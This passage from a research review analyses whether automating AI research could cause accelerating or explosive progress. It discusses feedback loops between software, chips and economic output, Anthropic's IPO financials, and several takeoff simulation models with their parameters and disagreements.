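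These arguments could continue for a long time without better data. On current data, the sceptical reading is somewhat stronger for the present, because the condition fails under every combination except the most favourable one. It is much weaker as a forecast, because most of the measures are rising and the latest detailed ones are already several months old.

### What companies could publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published more than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research (2026)*, a paper from October, lists contributor productivity and the role of AI in development among Anthropic's measures. OpenAI's measures include the speed of experiments and how often agents succeed or need help on tasks of different lengths. Neither company has said what values of these measures would lead it to limit automation.

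Few of these measures fit into the condition. Cunningham and colleagues most want three things. The first is how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, which outsiders could estimate if they knew the training compute of models released since 2024. The other two are a breakdown of each company's research spending by people, data, experiments and inference, and direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances that came from AI. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) also suggest tracking how researchers divide their time, and recommend that outside organisations collect some of the data.

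Surveys could be improved cheaply. METR advises companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers or people who study productivity, who may judge value more accurately than the staff themselves. It also wants to survey the same people repeatedly, to compare their forecasts with their later reports.

Nobody has measured ε_R. To do so, a company would have to randomly assign its newest model to some teams and an older one to others, then compare how much research they complete. Comparing teams with and without AI would not be enough, because the condition depends on how much a better model adds. Comparing two models would also avoid the problem that spoiled METR's second trial, because nobody would have to work without AI. If the two models were five points apart, the teams with the newer one would need to supply about 2.2 times as much research effort to reach the 15% threshold,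 and a fairly small trial could detect a difference that large.

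## What growing demand for AI does to research

Most calculations so far held compute fixed, to see whether software progress could accelerate on its own. In practice, AI companies keep buying more compute, using revenue from customers and money from investors who expect more customers. How much this speeds up progress depends on what the companies spend the money on.

### Chips, chip research and software research

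Extra money can pay for more chips of today's design, research into better chips, or research into better software. Only the research counts as effort in the growth equation. Buying twice as many chips gives a company twice the computing power, but the next doubling costs twice as much.

The table shows what happens if one kind of spending suddenly doubles and then grows at its old rate. It reuses the illustrative values from earlier: λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 for software, with effort doubling every year, and λ = 1 and β = 0.2 for chips, with research doubling every 10 years.

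| Spending that doubles | Gain over the old path after one year | After five years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips of today's design | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| Software research | 1.4× | 2.1× | 2.3× |
| Chip research | 1.4× | 3.6× | 32× |

Chip research eventually has by far the largest effect, but only about half of the 32-fold gain arrives within 20 years, and physical limits could prevent the rest. The table also omits the time needed to turn a new design into finished chips.

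Real purchases don't divide this neatly, because companies use some of their new chips for research. Chip makers also spend part of their income on the next design.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic had to publish its accounts in October 2026 because it planned to sell shares to the public. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives the company's revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026, revenue was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier.

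Anthropic's compute bill grew more slowly, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the later bill, or about two-thirds, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. A year earlier, these uses made up at least $1.20 billion, or about half.

The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues). Nvidia's revenue from AI chips doubles about every 12 months, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025).

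| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 14× | 3.2 months |
| Anthropic's compute spending on training, research and internal use | Same | 4.9× | 5.2 months |
| Anthropic's total compute spending | Same | 3.8× | 6.2 months |
| World stock of AI computing power | Since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Anthropic's staff | September 2025 to September 2026 | 2.7× | 8.4 months |
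| Nvidia's revenue from AI chips | Years before 2025 | 2× | 12 months |
| Nvidia's research spending | 2016–2021 | 1.19× | 4 years |

The last row comes from Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* and is too old to show how Nvidia responded to the AI boom. The gap between chip sales and chip research is still a reason not to assume that the two grow together.

Anthropic's figures also suggest that its research effort grew roughly fourfold in a year, if staff make up a third of research costs and compute two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI. If Anthropic also got 49% more computation for each dollar, its research effort grew about fivefold. Both estimates are higher than the threefold growth that Cunningham and colleagues assume for the industry. But the staff count includes people who do no research, and the compute figure includes final training runs. Anthropic also grew faster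 than the industry, partly by taking customers from competitors.

Anthropic's revenue growth has since slowed. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports revenue of $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third, a doubling time of 5.4 months, compared with 2.3 months from the first quarter to the second. Compute spending accelerated over the same period. Anthropic spent about $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months of the year, more than half of it in the third quarter.

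### From revenue back to research

Better AI earns more revenue, and companies spend part of that revenue on research that improves the AI further. This economic loop can relieve the shortage of compute that holds back the software loop.

Suppose that AI does all the research work that staff used to do, and that this labour still makes up a third of research costs. The company spends a constant share of its revenue on research, and a 1% improvement in software raises revenue by e%. The supply of AI labour then grows with both software and compute purchases, while experimental compute grows only with purchases. Each 1% improvement in software raises research effort by (1/3 + e)%, so the acceleration sustains itself if

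r × (1/3 + e) > 1.

With r = 1 and no extra revenue, the left side is 1/3, and progress slows. The condition holds if e is above 2/3, meaning each doubling of software efficiency raises revenue by at least 59%. This assumes chip prices stay the same, but if every AI company earns more at once, some of the extra money will go toward higher chip prices instead of more chips.

Nobody has measured e. Anthropic's sales rose partly because its models improved, but also because businesses started using AI agents. Growth from new adoption ends once most potential customers have adopted the technology.

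Investors can start the loop by funding research before revenue does. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Mowshowitz interprets its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. Some of the money comes from Amazon and Google, which also sell Anthropic computing power. If investors lost confidence in AI, Anthropic could lose research funding even while its sales were growing.

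In the short run, demand can also take compute away from research. Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool and says customers have consistently wanted more than it had available. In the first half of 2026, it used about 27% of its compute budget to serve paying customers and about 66% for training, research and internal use. If sales had doubled with no new chips or efficiency gains, the 66% share would have had to fall to about 39%.

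Anthropic buys most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so when sales surge it can't quickly get more chips at the usual price, and short-term compute costs more. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the third-quarter loss to such purchases. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, but the third-quarter figures imply a fall to about $1.70.

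Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on compute and infrastructure, with $70 billion due in the next 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. That $70 billion is about 1.8 times what Anthropic would spend in a year at its third-quarter pace, so its compute will probably keep growing, though the contracts alone don't guarantee that it will grow fourfold again in a year. Some of the contracts are also easy to cancel. Anthropic can end its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

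### Software, chip technology and chip production

AI could also do the work that turns money into better chips and more of them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods.
- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the equipment maker ASML.
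- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories, and even mine the raw materials.

The software loop has the shortest delays. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but it makes little difference until factories have produced many of the chips. New factories take years to build.

Suppose the number of chips in use doubles every 12 months, and a design that is twice as fast replaces the old one in every factory tomorrow. A year later, half of all chips use the new design, and total computing power is 1.5 times what it would have been with the old one. After two years, that ratio is 1.75. A software improvement of the same size could reach every chip within days.

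New computing capacity can take years to arrive. Anthropic, for example, has contracts for one large batch, valued by Tom's Hardware at $125–150 billion, that Google and other suppliers will deliver between 2028 and 2031. The data centres also need electricity, which Cunningham and colleagues list alongside capital and the growth of the wider economy as a possible limit on compute.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to take over software research first, because AI companies can observe their own work and generate the training data they need. Chip research depends more on knowledge that specialists pass on in person and on physical experiments that take time to check. Chip production needs capable robots, which have improved slowly.

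Of the three loops, the production loop may be the most likely to sustain acceleration once it starts. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, as long as raw materials don't run short, and any improvement in robot technology would increase output further. The three authors give this loop about an 80% chance of sustaining acceleration alone and about a 90% chance combined with the other two. These are their judgements for full automation, leaving aside regulation and conflict.

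By the same judgements, software could contribute more than half of the potential growth in effective compute. Better software could raise it by about 13 factors of ten before reaching physical limits, better chips by another 6, and making more chips on Earth by another 5.

### Weak loops that are strong together

Demand matters most when several feedback loops run at once, because each can strengthen the others. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek treat the economy as a network of technologies in which progress in one can speed up research in another. They summarize the paper in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*.

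A two-sector example shows the basic idea. Suppose that AI does 60% of software research, where r is 1, and 10% of chip research, where r is 5. Human staff and spending on chips stay fixed, and σ between tasks is 1. A doubling of the AI workforce then has these effects:

- software research eventually makes software 2^(0.6 × 1), or 1.52, times as efficient;
- chip research eventually makes chips 2^(0.1 × 5), or 1.41, times as good for the money.

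Either gain alone would expand the AI workforce by less than the doubling that produced it, so each round of growth would be smaller than the last. But the size of the workforce depends on software multiplied by hardware, so the combined gain is 1.52 × 1.41 = 2.14. The first doubling therefore leads to more than another doubling, and growth accelerates.

But the chip gains arrive later. For the first year or more, the company has only the software gain, and progress may slow, which could lead an observer to conclude that the loop had failed.

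For any such network, Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a loop as the product of the elasticities along it, and the strength of the whole system as the sum over all the loops. A weak link therefore weakens every loop that passes through it but no others.

### The 13% result

The paper extends this idea to the whole economy. Before automation, the main loop runs from output to investment in machines and back to output. This loop can't produce explosive growth because each additional machine adds less when the number of workers stays the same. AI lets machines replace workers in some tasks, including research, which creates new loops.

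Growth becomes explosive when a dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. Whether it does depends on labour's share of national income, the returns to research in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector. One estimate, which uses research returns from Bloom and colleagues and from Ho and colleagues, is that AI has to perform only 13% of tasks for growth to become explosive, if the share is the same in every sector.

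A simplified version with values from the historical record shows where such a low figure can come from. Let AI perform a share f of tasks everywhere, and let spending on compute grow in line with output. If the AI workforce grows by 1%, the labour available in each sector grows by f%. For every 1% of extra labour:

- software eventually improves by 1% (r = 1);
- chip price-performance improves by 5% (r = 5);
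- output grows by 1% because there is more labour and, in time, as many more machines to go with it;
- output grows by another 0.5% because of research outside AI, where r is 0.3 and labour's share of income is 60% (0.3/0.6).

All of these enlarge the AI workforce, through software, chips or the money to buy compute. They add up to 7.5, so growth becomes explosive if 7.5 × f is above 1, which means f must be above 13.3%.

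The match with the published 13% is partly luck, because the full model weights the sectors differently. Automating a chip research task has five times the effect of automating an ordinary production task in the simplified version, but about ten times the effect in the published results.

The simplified version also shows how much the threshold depends on chip research.

| Where AI performs tasks | Share of tasks needed |
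|---|---|
| Everywhere | 13% |
| Everywhere, with r for chips at 2.5 instead of 5 | 20% |
| Everywhere, with chips at their physical limit | 40% |
| Chip research only | 20% |
| Software research only | 100% |
| Production of goods and services only | 100% |

If chips approached their limits before AI had spread through the economy, the threshold would triple. The estimate that r is 5 for chips is also based on decades when research grew slowly, and nobody knows whether it would hold during a very fast expansion.

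Growth would speed up well before the threshold. The authors calculate that automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate. In the simplified version, automating about 7% would double it, and automating 10% would make growth 3.6 times as fast.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues say that output could take many decades to explode just above the threshold. But in one of their rough calculations, where AI does all software research and a small fraction of everything else, output explodes within six years.

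That calculation and the 13% figure both ignore bottlenecks, because they assume a σ of 1 between tasks. If σ is lower, extra AI labour adds less and less. The authors call this endogenous dampening, and they cite work by Jones and Tonetti in which it limits the explosion. They believe such bottlenecks are important, but reply that growth could still explode if AI took over new tasks fast enough, as in the software loop.

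This seriously weakens the 13% figure as a forecast. With σ = 0.5, the value Benjamin Jones's evidence suggests for research teams, automating 13% of tasks could raise research effort by at most a third, even with unlimited AI labour. The figure is more useful for showing which links matter most, and the paper describes its result as a statement about possibility.

### When compute growth slows

Demand for AI could also grow less than expected. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect the time horizon of AI agents. Between 2019 and 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months while compute grew at a steady rate.

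In their model, horizons depend on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute,

where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and r is the indirect effect through research. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of time horizons.

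The researchers checked whether γ is constant by comparing small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A given percentage increase in compute came with a roughly constant percentage increase in the horizon, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within each group of measurements. The gains tapered off slightly for the largest models, and the researchers don't treat two families as decisive evidence.

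One projection uses OpenAI's 2025 forecasts of its own spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under this projection, agents that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For agents that complete them 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years. Delays are longer for harder tasks because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the tapering in the largest models is real, the delay for week-long tasks would also be seven years, instead of two.

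Time horizons have grown faster recently, so the dates are probably too late. The estimated delays depend mainly on whether research needs compute in fixed proportion. Adding human researchers to the model only slightly weakens the effect of halving compute growth, which then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That calculation gives labour two-thirds of the weight, although Ho and Whitfill's estimate gave two-thirds to compute. Using their weights would bring the figure closer to 50%.

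A larger problem, which Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge, is that the model rules out a software loop by assumption. If AI researchers could make progress without more experiments, slower compute growth would matter less. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expects limits on compute to slow the trend in time horizons somewhat, though it thinks companies will make up for part of the loss by investing more in algorithms. METR adds that AI will probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours.

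The forecast may also be too optimistic in assuming that chips keep improving at their past rate. If AI companies bought fewer chips than expected, chip makers would have less money for research, and price-performance would eventually improve more slowly.

### The size of the economy

Even without a disappointment, AI investment can't outgrow the economy forever. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $68 billion. World output is a little over $100 trillion. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing 14-fold a year, it would exceed world output in less than three years. At the slower third-quarter pace, it would do so in less than five.

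Investment would reach its limit sooner. Suppose AI investment is 1% of world output and could rise to 5% at most. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 5% in 21 months. After that it could grow only as fast as the economy, normally about 3% a year.

Progress would then slow but not stop. If research staff and spending level off while chips keep improving by 49% a year, and compute makes up two-thirds of research costs, research effort would grow 1.3-fold a year. With r = 1, software would eventually improve at the same rate. Effective compute would double about once a year, compared with four times a year on the recent trend. The slowdown would take a few years to show fully because software responds to effort with a lag.

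The ceiling on investment rises if AI speeds up the economy. In the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, investment never outgrows output, but growth can still explode because output accelerates too. If investment reaches its limit before AI noticeably raises economic growth, however, the recent growth in research effort will end before the feedback between AI and economic growth is strong enough to replace it.

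### Automated research or broad automation

This is an argument for focusing less on automated AI research and more on automation in the rest of the economy. On this view, research automation gives companies better software but leaves them short of chips, factories and power. Companies can pay for those only if AI does useful work for many customers.

The simplified model supports part of this argument. In the model, automation beyond the AI companies makes the threshold easier to reach, but mostly through its effect on research. If AI did all software research, that would only just reach the threshold, and a shortage of experimental compute would keep it below. Doing 13% of tasks across the economy would be enough. Two-thirds of the effect of that 13% comes from chip research, and only about an eighth comes directly from producing goods and services.

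Cunningham and colleagues give another reason to doubt that AI's success in research will spread to other work. They distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising training code, from the broad capabilities that most jobs need. Better algorithms might rapidly improve the narrow capabilities but add little to the broad ones. AI research could then accelerate for a while without bringing in much more revenue, and the economic loop would stay weak.

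The argument for automated research is mostly about timing, because software is easier to automate than factories and its gains arrive in months. AI might do nearly all software research while still doing only a few percent of the work elsewhere. If compute limits reduced the strength of the software loop to 0.5, the whole system would pass the threshold once AI performed about 8% of tasks in the other sectors, compared with about 15% if AI did no software research.

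## Simulations of the whole path

A threshold condition, such as r being above 1, shows whether progress can keep accelerating, but not how quickly. One company above the threshold might double its pace of progress within a year, while another takes a decade. A simulation starts from current values, calculates how much research happens in the next month or year, updates the technology and repeats. It can estimate how fast progress becomes, how far it goes before something stops it, and whether AI transforms software, chips or the wider economy first.

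Simulating the whole path takes many more assumptions, for example about how companies will spend their money and how much room for improvement remains. Modellers usually run the simulation thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, a method known as Monte Carlo. The spread of results reflects uncertainty about the inputs, but not the chance that the model itself is wrong.

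### The Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson published the Full Takeoff Model in 2023 along with his *Takeoff speeds report*. The model estimates when AI could do all cognitive work, and how much earlier it could do 20% of it. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model has three core production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.67.

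In each step, economic output funds more chips and research, which make larger training runs possible, and those runs allow AI to automate more tasks. Hardware, software, automation and output are therefore all endogenous. Population and the general level of productivity follow fixed paths.

Investment in the model follows assumed rules, with spending on AI rising faster once people "wake up" to its economic potential. The simulated companies never compare costs with expected profits, so investment would keep rising even if they couldn't earn the money back.

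In Davidson's simulations, the median date for AI that could do all cognitive work is 2045. The median time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it is 3.6 years, counting only the runs in which full automation arrives before 2100. Research tends to speed up before the rest of the economy because Davidson assumed that a shortage of physical equipment limits ordinary production more than it limits research.

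The date of full automation depends heavily on how much training compute it requires. Davidson's median estimate was 10^36 operations. The length of the transition depends on the gap between the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the compute needed to automate all of them. If full automation required 10,000 times as much compute, for example, and effective compute grew 16-fold a year, the transition would take about 3.3 years. Automated research would shorten this, and a shortage of money would lengthen it.

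### An economy run by a planner

Epoch AI's *GATE* replaces the spending rules with an imaginary planner, who maximises the value of consumption over time by dividing the world's output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner also divides compute between training, which lets AI do more kinds of work, and inference, which supplies more AI workers for the tasks AI can already do.

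In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much compute each further step of automation will take and counts every benefit of research to society. Real companies know much less and capture only part of the benefit, so they would probably invest less. Users can switch on two additions to the model, one that lowers the returns the planner sees and one that makes the planner uncertain whether full automation is possible.

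The planner also can't buy unlimited chips at today's price. The cost of expanding the stock of chips rises roughly with the fourth power of the rate of investment, and chips wear out or become obsolete at 30% a year. Hardware and software also have ceilings, and the growth rate of each falls in proportion to the number of doublings left before its ceiling. If software could improve 10,000-fold in total, its growth rate would be half the usual value after a 100-fold improvement.

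The software and hardware equations have the same form as the growth equation, but research effort is measured in dollars. *GATE* starts from an r of 1.25 for software and 5.2 for hardware per unit of research labour. It then assumes that 1% more spending buys only about 0.35% more effective labour, which lowers the returns per dollar to about 0.44 and 1.8. The resulting λ for software is 0.14, so a tenfold increase in the research budget makes software progress only 1.4 times as fast. The paper's table of default values lists a lower λ, 0.0625.

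Measuring research in dollars also removes the software loop. Better software makes the economy richer, and the planner can spend some of the extra income on research, but AI researchers never directly replace human ones. *GATE* therefore can't show software progress accelerating on a fixed budget. It is more useful for studying how investment and output respond to automation. It uses a σ of 0.61 between tasks, and its outputs include world output, consumption, the share of automated tasks and the size of the largest training run. The speed of automation again depends mainly on the gap in compute between the first newly automated tasks and the last.

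### A software loop with a ceiling

The simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) leaves out the economy. It begins on the day AI fully automates research at an AI company and holds compute fixed from then on. Research labour grows in proportion to the level of software, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and experimental compute is 1.

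They define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. To estimate how much this would speed up software progress, they used several methods:

- Five AI researchers gave estimates that imply a speed-up of about 10-fold when asked directly, and 28-fold when asked about each source of gains separately.
- A calculation from researchers' views on how much a smaller compute budget would slow them down gave 21-fold.
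- The growth equation gave 15-fold. Thirty times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast, because they duplicate work and share the same chips. Thinking 30 times as fast adds another factor of 5.5, because it causes no duplication.

Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easier improvements.

After the jump, r determines whether progress speeds up further. Their median estimate of r is 1.2, for labour alone. It starts from Erdil and colleagues' estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and includes Davidson's adjustments for more capable AI, post-training and fixed compute, plus an adjustment for the easy gains that researchers will have used up by about 2030. Each adjustment is a rough judgement. Together, the upward ones almost triple the estimate, and the downward ones then cut it by more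 than two-thirds.

The simulation also needs a ceiling on software efficiency. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 operations, whereas a human brain performs about 10^24 in its first 30 years. That suggests training could become about 10,000 times as efficient just by matching human learning. They then add several more factors of ten for better data and learning algorithms. They put the total at 6 to 16 factors of ten and call this a massive remaining uncertainty. As software approaches the ceiling, r falls steadily to zero. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, and progress then slows.

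They report results in years of progress at the recent rate, counting gains from both software and compute. Because they attribute half of recent progress to software, three years of overall progress take six years' worth of software progress. If the pace never changed after the initial jump, making that much progress in one year would require a sixfold speed-up. In their distribution, 60% of the values are above six. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for the other results.

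| Progress at the recent rate | Share of simulations | Share if the pace stayed constant after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years' worth within one year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years' worth within one year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years' worth within four months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years' worth within four months | 12% | 0% |

The results for one year are almost the same with and without the feedback loop, because runs in which progress accelerates roughly cancel out those in which it slows. These results therefore depend mostly on the guess about the initial jump. The loop matters for the most extreme results, the bursts of progress within four months.

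Two variants address objections to the basic version. In the first, companies have to retrain their AI systems during the explosion, so they use part of each software improvement to shorten training. Retraining hardly changes the results, but the variant lets training times shrink indefinitely, which Ord doubts is possible. The second variant starts before full automation and raises the speed-up gradually over five years. The share of simulations with ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%, which Davidson and Houlden attribute to the higher r and more distant ceiling they used for this variant.

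### Coding first, then research taste

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, models the stages before full automation in more detail. In its AI Futures Model, released in late 2025, AI first takes over coding and later "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Compute and human staff grow at assumed rates. Extra AI coding labour helps less and less if the company can't run more experiments, but better taste gets more progress out of each experiment. The model produces dates for milestones from the full automation of coding to superintelligence.

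In the model, whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly taste improves as AI gets better, compared with how quickly ideas get harder to find, rather than on a single r. Hardly anyone has measured this. Anthropic's comparison of Claude's suggestions with its researchers' decisions is related evidence, but it doesn't show how much faster the research would have gone.

The project's earlier forecast for *AI 2027* put about 8 months between an AI that surpasses the best human coders and one that far surpasses the best human researchers, and another 5 months between that and superintelligence in every field. Davidson and Houlden estimate that this amounts to roughly ten years of progress in 13 months, and that their own simulation gives about a 20% chance of faster progress than that. The conversion to years of progress is very rough, because it equates gaps in skill between researchers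 with amounts of effective compute.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months for METR's time horizon and moved the project's expected dates earlier. The forecasts are sensitive to this doubling time because the model uses time horizons to predict when AI will be able to do all the coding.

### Why more AI workers may not be enough

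In most of these models, enough mediocre researchers can match a brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His October 2026 model therefore separates two kinds of progress: *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, the research output per unit of compute on those tasks.

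The model keeps the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed. People do the tasks that AI can't, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, so neglected tasks hold back the rest. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and σ is 0.5. The table shows its total research effort, measured in human researchers, for different amounts of AI labour.

| AI labour, in researcher-equivalents | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
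|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 360 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,800 | 379 | 1,818 | 1,900 |
| 9,000 | 396 | 5,263 | 9,100 |

If AI can do half the tasks, ten times as much AI labour raises research effort by only 10%, because effort is already close to the fourfold limit from Benjamin Jones's formula. Conversely, in the first row, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because the same 900 AI workers have to cover more tasks.

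To keep accelerating, the company therefore needs to move down and to the right in the table at the same time. Tadepalli expresses this as two conditions:

- efficiency returns: AI labour must double more than once for each doubling of cumulative research effort;
- capability returns: the limit set by the remaining human tasks must also double more than once.

Whichever grows more slowly, capability or efficiency, determines the long-run result, because growth in one can't compensate for slow growth in the other.

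The model never reaches full automation, but the share of tasks left to people can shrink quickly enough for progress to accelerate. The model also defines the two terms unusually. It counts AI learning to do a familiar task better as efficiency, because it treats doing a task better as equivalent to doing it more cheaply. The model therefore assumes that quantity can replace quality only within each task, where this is more plausible than for research as a whole.

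### Using task length to measure capability

Efficiency returns are the r for software that Tadepalli put at 1.07, based on past growth in efficiency and staff.

Capability is harder to measure because there is no complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to the length of METR's time horizon and none beyond it. The share of the work this covers depends on how working hours are spread across short and long tasks.

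For this he uses 96 tasks that METR timed with skilled people. Among tasks longer than four hours, the share of work in tasks longer than T is roughly proportional to T^(−1.31). Each doubling of the time horizon then lets AI take over 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60%, of the work that people still do. If people do 20% of the work, one doubling leaves them with about 8%.

The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, but some of that came from growth in compute, which the model holds fixed. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. The calculation uses continuous growth rates, the natural logarithms of yearly growth factors:

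capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.45.

Here 1.93 is the growth rate of the time horizon, 0.61 is σ and 0.86 is the growth rate of research staff. The top line means people's share of the work falls by about two-thirds each year. Dividing by 1 − σ gives the growth rate of the limit on research, which rises about 20-fold a year. By this estimate, human bottlenecks would disappear much faster than the loop requires.

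The method depends on very little data about long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, so none resembles a research project that lasts months. If the fit includes every task above one hour, the exponent falls from 1.31 to 0.52 and capability returns fall to about 1.4, which would still satisfy the condition. A more serious problem is that METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. If AI is worse at vague tasks, or improves at them more slowly, task length overstates how much research AI can take over.

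### Both conditions in 49% of draws

Tadepalli drew the six inputs 200,000 times from ranges based on published estimates.

| | Baseline | Median | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The median for capability returns is well below the baseline because the ranges for σ and the task-length exponent extend further down than up. Efficiency returns alone are too low for an explosion in 37% of draws, capability returns alone in 7%, and both in another 7%. Efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80% of draws, and Tadepalli considers this result more robust than the 49% share of draws with an explosion.

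The 49% is the share of draws that meet both conditions when the inputs come from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Other reasonable choices would change it considerably. For example, leaving out the estimate that efficiency grows only about 9% a year would raise the share of draws that meet the efficiency condition from 56% to roughly 70%. Including experimental compute in research effort would instead lower it to about 30%.

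The model also leaves out considerations that could change the answer in either direction. It omits experimental compute, and it includes the possibility that AI chooses research directions much better than any person only as an efficiency gain on that task. It doesn't apply once AI has automated all research.

The growth of efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and the other five inputs together account for 24%. The rest depends on how the inputs combine. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth meet both conditions, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli suggests that regulators who want to slow AI could target efficiency. At the baseline, lowering its returns by only about 6% would rule out an explosion in the model. But the true value of those returns could easily be 0.5 or 2, so nobody knows how large a cut would be enough.

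The calculation also doesn't show how fast an explosion would be. With returns of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research would eventually raise the growth rate by only about 5%. Even if both conditions held, the acceleration could go unnoticed for years.

### What explains the disagreements

| Model | r | σ | How investment is set | Main output | What drives it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
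| Full Takeoff Model | 5.2 for hardware | 0.67 | Assumed rules | Full automation by 2045 and a 3.6-year transition (medians) | Compute needed for automation |
| *GATE* | 1.25 for software and 5.2 for hardware, per unit of labour | 0.61 | A planner maximises the value of consumption | Paths for the economy and AI under the user's settings | Compute needed for automation |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 for software | 1 | None; compute is fixed | 57% chance of three years of progress in one | The initial jump |
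| AI Futures Model | No single value | Below 1 for coding and experiments | Assumed growth of compute and staff | Dates for milestones | Time horizons and research taste |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability | 0.61 | None; compute and staff are fixed | Both conditions hold in 49% of draws | Growth of efficiency |

Much of the disagreement comes from the structure of the models, and no new estimate of r would reconcile *GATE* with Davidson and Houlden's model. The two use almost the same r for software, 1.25 and 1.2 respectively. But in *GATE*, AI can speed up research only by making the economy richer, while in Davidson and Houlden's model, AI researchers immediately improve the software they run on.

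The same is true of Davidson and Houlden's model and Tadepalli's. In Davidson and Houlden's, r is above 1 in about 58% of draws, and in Tadepalli's, efficiency returns are above 1 in 56%. Tadepalli's figure falls to 49% only because capability also has to grow fast enough. But Davidson and Houlden ask what happens after full automation, while Tadepalli asks whether partial automation can advance fast enough to sustain itself. Both conditions could hold during a slow acceleration, and a large initial jump could produce several fast years even if neither held.

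Different inputs explain more of the gap between Davidson and Houlden's results and those of *AI 2027*. The *AI 2027* forecast estimated that AI matching the best human researchers would make software progress 417 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden's speed-up never exceeds 32 times, though it is for less capable AI.

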